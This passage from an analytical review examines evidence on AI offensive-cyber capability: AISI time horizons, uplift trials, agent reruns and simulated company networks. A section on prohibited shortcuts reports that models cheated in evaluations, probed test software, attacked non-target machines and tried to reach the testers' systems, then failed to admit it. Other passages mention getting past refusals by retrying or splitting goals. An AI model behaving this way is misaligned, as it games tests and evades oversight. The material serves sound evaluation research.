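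Most of the recent estimates fall between four and six months, which is good evidence that the growth does not depend on AISI's particular tasks. It is weaker evidence about real attacks, because all these studies use the same basic method. If models improve faster on tidy, self-contained tasks than on a company's network, every estimate in the table would overstate their progress in real attacks.

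### Why the longest tasks matter most

The human times are a weak point, but they distort the doubling time only if their errors differ between short and long tasks. If AISI's experts all took twice as long as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes should have been 8. The doubling time would not change, because each model's horizon would still be the same multiple of the previous model's. But if the times were right for short tasks and twice too long for long ones, the newest models would appear to have gained one more doubling than they did, because their horizons depend on the long tasks.

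Peters had a version of this problem with the completion times he took from Cybench, which come from the fastest teams in competitions. In the discussion under *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), he agreed that these times are hard to compare with other human times. He had used them as reference points for many of his other estimates, and thought they might help explain why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's. In his study, the best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of 6 minutes at a 50% success rate.

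AISI has the least data on its longest tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for any of the six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

To show the resulting uncertainty, AISI drew 1,000 random samples from its own tasks and runs, allowing repeats, and estimated the horizon again from each sample. The upper end of the range is very high for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because they fail so rarely that the results don't show at what task length they would start to fail. Resampling also cannot correct for a poor choice of tasks. Every sample drawn from six long tasks contains only those tasks in different proportions, so if all six happen to suit AI models, every sample will too.

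### What the 2.5-million-token cap does

AISI says that its cap understates what models can do, but it keeps the cap because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. That calculation requires finding the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%. If a model solves nearly everything up to the longest task, that length is somewhere beyond 12 hours, and the data are equally consistent with 20 hours and 200.

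Because of the token cap, a new model can get a longer horizon either by solving problems that its predecessor could not solve at all, or by solving problems within the cap that its predecessor needed more tokens to solve. Attackers benefit from both, but using fewer tokens matters less to those who can pay for more. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

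That study, which AISI carried out with the security company Irregular, shows how much a small token budget can understate a model's ability. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time AISI doubled the number of tokens, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could cross a threshold in a risk assessment.

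Lyptus Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. The fivefold increase in budget therefore raised the horizon by about 1.8 doublings, equal to about ten months of model development at the 5.7-month doubling time Lyptus estimates.

A fixed token cap makes models comparable, but it probably hides more of the newer models' ability, since AISI and Irregular found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did. If so, the true doubling time is shorter than the measured one. The cap also rules out whole kinds of task. No model in another AISI study solved one of the institute's simulated company networks with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

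Comparisons between models seem to change less with the token budget than the time horizons themselves do. To measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, AISI matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results. The matches were the same with 2.5 million tokens on 70 tasks as with 50 million tokens on all 96.

### How scores move when an attacker adapts the agent

AISI also uses a simple scaffold, while attackers can modify theirs. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, studied how much an attacker could improve an agent without outside help. They took an open-weight model and tried five methods:

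- let the agent attempt each challenge repeatedly;
- allow more steps in each attempt;
- have the model rewrite its own instructions after a failure;
- retrain the model on its own successful attempts;
- have the model redesign the workflow in its scaffold.

All five methods raised scores. On a set of CTF challenges written for high-school students, the best method improved on the original agent's result by more than 40% for less than $36 of computing time. Rewriting the instructions was the most efficient method, requiring only one extra request to the model after each failure. The model is now old and the challenges were easy, so the exact gain won't carry over to current models. The gain also overstates the improvement in skill, because the original agent's 58% was its success rate on a single attempt, while the improved agent could try many times.

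Whether a real attacker could make the same gains depends on the target. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from those where earlier attempts have lasting effects. Someone trying to crack a stolen password file can start again as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures, which may also alert the defenders. Repeated attempts and rewritten instructions help mainly against targets that can be reset, while retraining and workflow changes, which the attacker makes beforehand, can help against both kinds. A CTF can nearly always be restarted, so extra attempts raise CTF scores more than they would raise an intruder's chances on a monitored network.

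A horizon therefore describes a model together with a scaffold and a budget. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that how a token limit affects validity depends on the claim. If the claim is about a model's general ability to carry out cyberattacks, a limit that stops the agent early makes the measurement wrong. If the claim covers only one combination of model, scaffold and budget, the measurement may be right, but someone still has to show that it applies to attackers who use other combinations. AISI carefully makes the narrower claim about Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this can easily become the broader one in press summaries and policy documents.

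### Prohibited shortcuts and why testers read the logs

A model can also get the flag in a way that the task's rules forbid. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. AISI uses the word without implying an intention to deceive. It used a language model to check the full record of each run for cheating. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to.

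The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates for five models over 475 runs each, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. It found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it cheated.

The shortcuts included searching the internet for published solutions, probing the evaluation software for the answer and attacking machines other than the target. When AISI accidentally made a task impossible, one model used an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems.

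These rates count attempts to cheat. A successful shortcut inflates a score only if nobody catches it, and AISI manually reviews the records behind all its published capability results. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results, but AISI acknowledges that reviewers cannot count the cases they missed. Even a few missed cases could matter for the longest tasks in the suite, where one wrongly credited task is a sixth of the evidence.

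AISI tried two checks that take less work, asking models about their shortcuts and reading their written reasoning, and found both unreliable. When asked, models did not consistently acknowledge their shortcuts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. The written reasoning often didn't mention the shortcut, and in some cases it discussed whether an action would be cheating and the model then took that action anyway. AISI reports that cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

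Discarding every run with a shortcut would be a different error, because some shortcuts demonstrate skills that a real intruder would use. For example, a model that takes control of the machine hosting the test has broken the test's rules, but real attackers aren't bound by such rules. Finding the flag in a blog post, however, is no evidence that a model could break into a company, since the company's passwords wouldn't be published that way. Testers can learn what the model did, and so whether a shortcut is evidence of risk, only from the logs.

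Testers can also find scores that are too low by reading the logs. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases from several testing organisations in which agents failed because a tool was missing or broken, or were marked as failing because the model refused the task. In one case, a scoring bug in a METR task suite caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When AISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused reverse-engineering tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. A tester who looked only at the final scores would have mistaken those refusals for a lack of skill.

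### Splitting a score into its sources

Leaving out one model or raising one budget tests a single source of instability at a time. Generalisability theory, which psychologists developed for tests of people, estimates several together. In its simplest form, it treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + task effect + interaction of model and task

The model effect is how much better or worse a model does than the others across all tasks, and the task effect is how easy a task is for all the models. The interaction is whatever remains, such as one model doing unusually well on cryptography tasks. Unless testers repeat each run, the interaction also includes random variation between runs.

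The theory then compares how much each part varies. For ranking models, the task effect drops out, because a hard task is equally hard for everyone who takes it. The interaction stays in, but it averages out as the number of tasks grows:

reliability of a ranking = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / number of tasks)

The result runs from 0, where the ranking is all noise, to 1, where another set of similar tasks would give the same ranking.

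*Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a small Stanford student project by Ho, ran four models once against each of two simulated targets, a business website and a water-treatment plant. It scored how safely the models operated, for instance whether the service stayed available, rather than how well they attacked. The model accounted for 75.0% of the variance in scores, the target for 2.8% and the interaction between them for 22.2%. With two targets, the reliability is 75.0 / (75.0 + 22.2/2), or 0.87. With one target it would be 0.77, and with ten it would be 0.97.

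Eight runs are too few to support a figure as high as 0.87, and Ho warns against treating the results as a definitive ranking. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a larger analysis of safety benchmarks, also could not estimate reliability precisely with only five models. Its confidence interval for reliability runs from 0 to 0.88, and it attributes about 59% of the variance to the interaction between model and benchmark.

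*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive study of AI agents along these lines, adds the scaffold as another source of variation. It analyses about 31,000 runs from 22 benchmarks and reports detailed results for nine of them, which cover areas such as programming, web browsing and customer service but not hacking. Reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, meaning a given model in a given scaffold, but from 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves, which should hold whatever the scaffold.

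Hardy and colleagues calculated that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the second kind of ranking by at most 0.10, because more tasks in the same few scaffolds cannot show how a model would do in a different one. They also found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings.

If cyber tasks behave in the same way, AISI can be fairly confident about which of two models does better in its own setup. It can be less confident in an absolute score, such as a horizon of 16 minutes, or in how the two models would compare in someone else's scaffold. AISI doesn't break down the variance in its published horizons into these sources. Its repeated runs would let it separate luck from the interaction between model and task, but it can't estimate the scaffold's effect with only one scaffold. AISI needs longer tasks because the best models it has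 tested now complete the existing ones. It would also learn a good deal by rerunning a sample of the existing tasks in two or three other scaffolds.

Those reruns would matter for any comparison with real attacks. Attackers who use the same model run it in many different scaffolds, so incident records would at best show whether some models help attackers more than others across all of them. Hardy and colleagues found that testing in one or two scaffolds is least dependable for this kind of comparison. A weak match between AISI's horizons and real intrusions could therefore mean that the tasks measure the wrong skills, or only that the models rank differently in attackers' scaffolds than in AISI's.

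## The RAND trial of novices with and without AI, and the rerun with agents

AISI's time horizons describe what a model can do alone. To learn how much a model helps a person, AISI commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, a non-profit research institute. Random assignment makes the groups with and without AI similar on average, so the AI is the likely cause of any difference in results too large to be explained by chance. RAND found little clear benefit from the chatbots of 2025. Four weeks after publishing that result, it reported that an AI agent had solved all the challenges used in the trial.

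### Who took part and how they did

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a trial in which 157 people attempted hacking exercises between September 2025 and January 2026. They ranged from novices to technical participants, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half had access to AI, and the other half were in control groups without it. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, which can explain a technique or write code but leave the person to carry out the attack.

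The exercises covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND used these exercises to build three attack chains, each a series of questions that follows an attack from start to finish.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant.

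Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and a fifth needed three or more follow-ups after a refusal. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with working safeguards. Someone using an open-weight model with its refusals removed would not have lost time to refusals.

Meta had tried to measure cyber uplift two years earlier, in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024). Novices completed 39 phases of an attack with a language model and 32 without, a gain of 22%. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.34). Everyone worked without the model first and then used it on a different challenge, so practice or an easier second challenge might also explain the gain. RAND's separate control groups avoid this problem.

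### What 157 people can show

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that AI made no difference, or that the trial was too small to detect the difference it made. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With two groups of equal size, the smallest difference a trial will detect 80% of the time is roughly:

smallest difference = 2.8 × √( [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / n )

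Here p is the completion rate without AI, q is the rate with AI, and n is the number of people in each group. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the false-positive rate at the usual 5%, and 0.84, which gives 80% power.

RAND's 157 participants make about 78 a side. Suppose that 30% of the control group finish the easiest chain, a rate assumed here for illustration. The formula then balances when about 51.5% finish with AI:

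2.8 × √( [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.515 × 0.485] / 78 ) = 0.215

AI would have to raise the completion rate by more than 21 points for the trial to detect the gain reliably. That threshold assumes a single comparison of all participants, but the 18-point gain was for novices alone. The table shows how the threshold changes for smaller groups, again assuming a 30% baseline. The group sizes in the last two rows are also assumptions.

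| People on each side | Gain the trial would detect 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a true gain of 18 points |
|---|---|---|
| 78 (all participants) | 22 points | 65% |
| 39 (half of them) | 30 points | 38% |
| 20 (a quarter of them) | 40 points | 22% |

With 39 novices in each group, the 95% confidence interval around an 18-point gain would run from about −3 to +39 points. That result would be consistent both with AI not helping novices at all and with AI more than doubling the share who finish.

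The evidence that novices gain more than technical people is even weaker. The two gains differ by 13 points, but with 39 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on that difference would be about 30 points either way. Aguirre and colleagues rightly call this limited evidence.

Detecting a true gain of 18 points with 80% power would take about 112 people per group, and detecting a gain of 5 points would take nearly 1,400. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter standard for new causal claims, limiting false positives to 0.5%. By that standard, RAND's whole sample could reliably detect only gains of about 28 points or more. The guidelines also put more emphasis on an effect's size and confidence interval than on whether it passes a threshold. For a trial like this one, reporting the size and interval is better than concluding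 "no uplift".

The harder chains are more informative because so few people finished them. If none of 78 people with AI completes a chain, the true completion rate is probably below 4% (3 divided by 78 is the approximate upper limit at 95% confidence). So the trial is decent evidence that a 2025 chatbot did not enable most people to carry out a difficult attack within the time allowed. It cannot rule out small changes in a low rate. A rise from 1% to 3% would triple the number of successful attackers in a large population, but a trial would need more than 750 people in each group to detect it reliably.

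Another weakness of the speed ratios is that they cover only people who completed a challenge. RAND assigned people to AI at random, but those who finished in each group may not be comparable. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, they were probably slow and lowered the AI group's average speed, so the true speedup might be larger than 2.2. It might also be smaller, because so few novices finished that a handful of quick ones could produce such a ratio.

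Small samples are common in this kind of research. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies of uplift in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, including a randomised comparison of 15 teams, a trial with 30 experts and a laboratory study with 8 people. None of the three found significant uplift. A small study can still detect a very large effect, as in another on the list, where 57 novices answered biology questions 4.16 times as accurately with AI.

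### Help with starting and help with finishing

AI helped the novices in RAND's trial most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in contrast to "execution" uplift, which is a boost at every step. They think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue.

AI help with getting started could alone produce a gain as large as the one RAND observed. In a hypothetical example, half of all novices get past the opening questions without AI, and 60% of those finish, so 30% finish overall. If AI raises the first figure to 80% and leaves the second at 60%, 48% finish, which is an 18-point gain even though AI didn't help with the difficult part.

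Results on the later questions may understate the uplift from AI, however, because only people who passed the earlier questions reach them. If AI helps weaker novices pass the early questions, the AI group will include more of them by the middle of the chain than the control group. AI could then be helping with the middle questions without any visible difference between the groups.

Onboarding uplift adds to expected harm mainly by increasing the number of people who attempt attacks, while execution uplift increases their chance of success. With onboarding in mind, RAND advises developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and advises security teams to prepare for attackers who persist longer. A trial that recruited only experienced hackers would miss onboarding uplift.

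Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, found clearer evidence with far fewer people, partly because they counted steps instead of completed attacks, so progress in unfinished attacks also counted. Their benchmark consists of eight tasks that script kiddies (low-skilled, opportunistic attackers) might realistically try, and experts checked that each step was feasible. In a study with 38 novices and 101 attempts, people with model-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

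The result is less certain when each task counts as one observation. Analyzed that way, a random person with AI code would do better than a random person without it 59% of the time (confidence interval 46% to 72%). A figure of 50% would mean no difference. Che and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to having only eight tasks. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how novices do on these tasks than on others an attacker might face.

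Like RAND, Che and colleagues found signs that weaker people gain most. Among participants who worked both with and without AI code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people who do badly on one task tend to do better on the next even without help.

The ten models in the benchmark rarely refused when Che and colleagues broke a harmful goal into harmless-looking steps. This is compatible with RAND's finding that half the AI group was refused at least once, because a person who sends dozens of requests may be refused once even if refusals are rare. The benchmark result suggests that a more practised user would have been refused less often.

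### The rerun with Claude Code

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total model fees. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. People intervened only minimally, to work around hung processes. Participants in RAND's trial had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

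Several things changed at once between the two studies:

| | Trial | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models up to August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Software | Chatbot | Agent that runs commands itself |
| Role of the person | Carries out the attack, with or without advice | Starts the agent and restarts it if it hangs |
| Who that person is | One of 157 participants | RAND's researchers |
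| Comparison without AI | Randomly assigned control groups | None |

The rerun can't show how much of the improvement came from newer models and how much from replacing the chatbot with an agent. The agent may account for much of it, since Claude Code already existed when the trial began and the GTG-1002 group was using it for espionage that same month. To separate the two causes, RAND could test the old and new models both as chatbots and as agents.

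A study of a live hacking competition suggests that the person using the AI can be the limiting factor. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 participants, who handed more and more of the work to an AI assistant as the event went on. Four autonomous agents also attempted the same challenges. Agents that directed their own prompting and tool use outperformed most of the human teams and came second overall. A capable model may be of little use to someone who asks the wrong question or mistypes a command, and using an agent removes many of those opportunities for error.

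The rerun measured what Claude Code can do, not uplift, because no novices used it. The agent could get a perfect score and still provide no uplift, for example if nobody outside RAND could get the software working.

That outcome is unlikely. Novices almost never solved the harder challenges, while the agent solved them from prompts that a novice could have written. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve them too, and note that a chatbot can help with the installation. This inference is reasonable for these challenges, although it doesn't show how many novices would succeed. The researchers knew that every challenge had a solution and what success would look like, but a beginner might give up when a process hung.

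A new trial could settle this with few participants because the effect should be large. If 2% of novices finished a hard chain alone and 50% finished it with an agent, 15 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. RAND's first trial needed far more people because it was designed to detect a small effect.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Testers have to reset the target between runs to prevent this, or the later model will look faster and cheaper than it is. The same behaviour is a danger on real systems, because a company that only partly cleans up after a break-in may leave the next attacker's agent with much of the work already done.

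### Why NeuroGrid seems to show the opposite

A competition held while the RAND trial was running appears to contradict the trial's tentative evidence that novices gain most. Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, ran NeuroGrid over 72 hours in November 2025, with 36 CTF challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams. IT Brief New Zealand covered the competition in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026).

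That headline fits the results for speed but not the results for challenges solved:

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate, relative to human-only teams | AI teams' speed, relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

The AI teams' advantage in solving challenges is largest when the comparison includes lower-ranked teams, which agrees with RAND's tentative finding. Only their advantage in speed grows with rank, and the two accounts of the event disagree about speed overall. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says that AI teams were marginally slower on average, while Hack The Box says they were 43% faster.

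The figure of 3.2 can also overstate the AI teams' advantage, because Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time against 20% for human teams, and another 5% of the time against 1%. The ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5, but AI teams solve only about 2.1 times as many challenges per team. Hack The Box's simpler comparison is 27% for AI teams against 16% for human teams, a ratio of 1.7, and appears to cover teams that completed at least one challenge.

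Teams chose whether to use AI, although Hack The Box calls the event a controlled comparison. Some teams built their own agents. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes how 0ca ran an agent called BoxPwnr, which finished fifth among the AI entrants. 0ca only started the agent, watched it and encouraged it to try something else when it gave up. CAI, a specialised hacking agent, solved 15 challenges in the first hour and led the AI teams from the sixth, according to its makers in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025). The best AI teams may therefore have been fast because their members had put a lot of work into their agents. That would make the speed advantage grow with rank even if AI gave everyone else the same benefit.

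Later evidence links AI use with strong performance. At Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 54 teams had designated agent accounts, and 33 of them finished in the top 100, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. The agents may have improved those teams' results, or strong teams may adopt agents sooner. Comparing teams with and without agents could therefore overstate how much AI helps, unless the comparison accounts for the skill teams already had.

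The rankings are also a problem because Hack The Box grouped teams by how they finished, which already reflects any help from AI, so a mediocre team with an excellent agent counts as elite. If Hack The Box calculated the top 5% separately for the 120 AI teams, that group would contain only six teams, and one or two of them could change the speed figure considerably.

Both trends could have less interesting explanations. The solve-rate advantage has to shrink near the top, because human teams that already solve most challenges leave little room for a higher rate. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. IT Brief New Zealand reports that weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. But the speed comparison includes only the challenges a team solved, so if AI lets weak teams eventually solve problems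 they would otherwise have abandoned, those late successes make them look slower.

NeuroGrid is useful evidence of what people with agents could achieve in late 2025. RAND's evidence about who gains most from AI is weak, but NeuroGrid doesn't outweigh it, because RAND randomly assigned who got AI.

### From RAND's challenges to real networks

Nobody defended the targets in RAND's challenges by watching for intruders, resetting passwords or disconnecting machines that behaved oddly. The sequence of questions also gave participants the structure of the attack, which a real intruder has to work out alone. Both make the exercises easier than breaking into a well-run company. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports a similar reservation from AISI about its own tests, which don't show how models would perform against defended company systems.

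In other respects, real attackers have it easier. They can work for months, buy stolen passwords, ask other criminals for help and switch targets when one proves difficult. A participant who failed RAND's hardest chain after eight hours might have found a neglected server on the internet that was no harder to attack than the easiest chain.

The rerun is therefore most relevant to unpatched, unmonitored systems. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. Script kiddies used to depend on code that better programmers had written, but Claude Code can write and run it on demand. Attacking a forgotten server with a known flaw is fairly similar to solving a CTF, while attacking a hospital network with a security team is much less so. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders who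 can detect and counter an attack. They also point out that AI may be helping defenders, which a test of attack alone doesn't measure.

Trials with people are less useful as forecasts because they take so long. RAND finished collecting data in January 2026 and published in May, when the newest models in the trial were about nine months old and attackers had already used agents in real operations. Anyone who used the trial to judge current risk that month would have underestimated the risk, though the trial may have been right about chatbots. The rerun with agents was much quicker, so testers could use similar runs to decide when a new trial with people is worth the expense.

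Aguirre and colleagues also recommend that AI developers and threat intelligence teams build a shared database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. Researchers could then use uplift trials to predict what the database will show. If AI mainly helps beginners get started, it should show more unskilled people attempting attacks but many stopping early. If agents now help novices through every stage of an attack, more attempts should succeed, probably against unpatched systems before well-defended ones.

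## Simulated company networks: The Last Ones and Zero Energy

AISI's cyber ranges require a model to carry out a whole chain of steps across a simulated company network with no person directing it, whereas RAND's challenges gave participants the order of the attack. No publicly released model had finished AISI's simulated attack on a company before April 2026, but by December two models had finished a much harder one in every run they completed.

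AISI turned to ranges because the CTFs it had adapted from public competitions were too simple and hardly represented the monitoring that real intruders face. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) described ranges with a variety of operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools, but more than a year later AISI's ranges still had no defensive tools.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. It starts with the attacker already inside the network, so it doesn't test the initial break-in. Nobody watches for intruders, and a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company.

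AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours for the whole attack. Other accounts estimate 14 hours. The gap between these estimates is about half a doubling on a time-horizon chart, or two to three months of progress at a doubling time of 4.7 months. By either estimate, The Last Ones takes longer than any task in AISI's timed suite, where the longest takes 12 hours. AISI doesn't use its ranges to calculate time horizons, because in spring 2026 it had only two of them.

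Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

Mythos Preview's ten attempts varied widely around their average of 22 steps. The three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, so the other seven averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6 usually completed.

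In a chain this long, a small gain at each step makes a large difference to the result. If every step had the same chance of success, and one failed step ended the run, then:

chance of finishing = (chance of success per step)^32

A model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish three runs in ten, and at 98.4% to finish six in ten. Raising the success rate per step by two percentage points would double the number of completed attacks.

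The steps are not equally hard. If they were, Mythos Preview's unfinished runs would have ended after about 12 steps, but they actually ended after 18, which suggests that the harder steps come later. A model that learned to get past one or two of those harder steps could finish far more often while hardly improving at anything else.

AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office IT, so AISI learned little about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment. The later checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

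### Progress up to 100 million tokens

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, 40 times the cap on its timed tasks. In AISI's chart of steps completed against tokens used, GPT-4o's line flattens early, while the lines for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber climb steeply after the first million tokens, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million, and AISI expects a larger budget would have taken it further. The gain from more tokens, like the gain from repeated attempts at a CTF, would probably be smaller on a monitored network, where each failure could alert the defenders.

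Some comparisons on the chart are more reliable than others because the models had different numbers of runs and different token limits. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs up to the full budget. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex had fifteen runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so a bend in their lines at 10 million may come from the smaller sample. AISI stopped GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million tokens, so the chart doesn't show how much further they might have got with more.

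### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview's first results in April, AISI warned that undefended ranges would soon stop distinguishing between the best models. It then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. AISI published the first results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

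Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network's design in detail. The US security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The network has three Active Directory forests, for corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's software for managing a company's accounts and computers, and a forest is a self-contained installation of it, so an intruder who controls one forest doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the machines.

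The models started on a machine with ordinary hacking tools and a connection to the network, but they had no account on the network. Their goal was to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research domain. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and Windows systems often accept this kind of hash in place of the password.

The Last Ones contains flaws planted in a fixed order, so its builders knew that a route to the goal existed. AISI and its partners planted none in Zero Energy. The models there received the goal but no hints, and had to find unintended weaknesses.

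AISI ran three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The technology journalist Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took about three times as long. Even so, $168 is less than an hour's pay for an expert earning $500,000 a year, the salary Google used to estimate the cost of the stages of an attack.

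Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. This work drew on cryptography and the internals of operating systems and network protocols. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. It may be somewhat less new than it looks, because the builders of the earlier ranges had left flaws for models to find, which gave models less reason to do such research.

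The Zero Energy results don't include a comparison between these models and Anthropic's. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three models, all from OpenAI, and AISI says only that it expects to test other developers' models in future. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* nevertheless describes the Astra models as far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths.

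### What made Zero Energy easier or harder

The most serious problem was a misconfigured router in the range. AISI had meant the models to break into outward-facing machines before working inwards, but the router let them fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network. They could therefore reach the protected services and domain controllers (the servers that run Active Directory) directly from their starting machine. AISI describes this as a position of "assumed compromise", though the models still had no login credentials.

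Real companies misconfigure routers too, so exploiting the mistake isn't unrealistic. But Zero Energy now leaves out roughly the same stage of an attack as The Last Ones does. The result is most relevant to attackers who already have access, for example through a stolen password.

AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, because they worked badly in a range built from virtual machines inside other virtual machines. Credential Guard keeps login secrets in an isolated part of a computer's memory, which makes it harder for an intruder who controls the computer to steal the credentials of others who have used it. Attackers often use stolen credentials to move through a Windows network, so turning the protections off could have made the task much easier, but it would have made little difference if the models' routes didn't depend on credentials in memory.

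The systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later, so any flaw that Microsoft and other suppliers had fixed since then remained unpatched. This is less unrealistic, since many companies are at least that far behind on updates.

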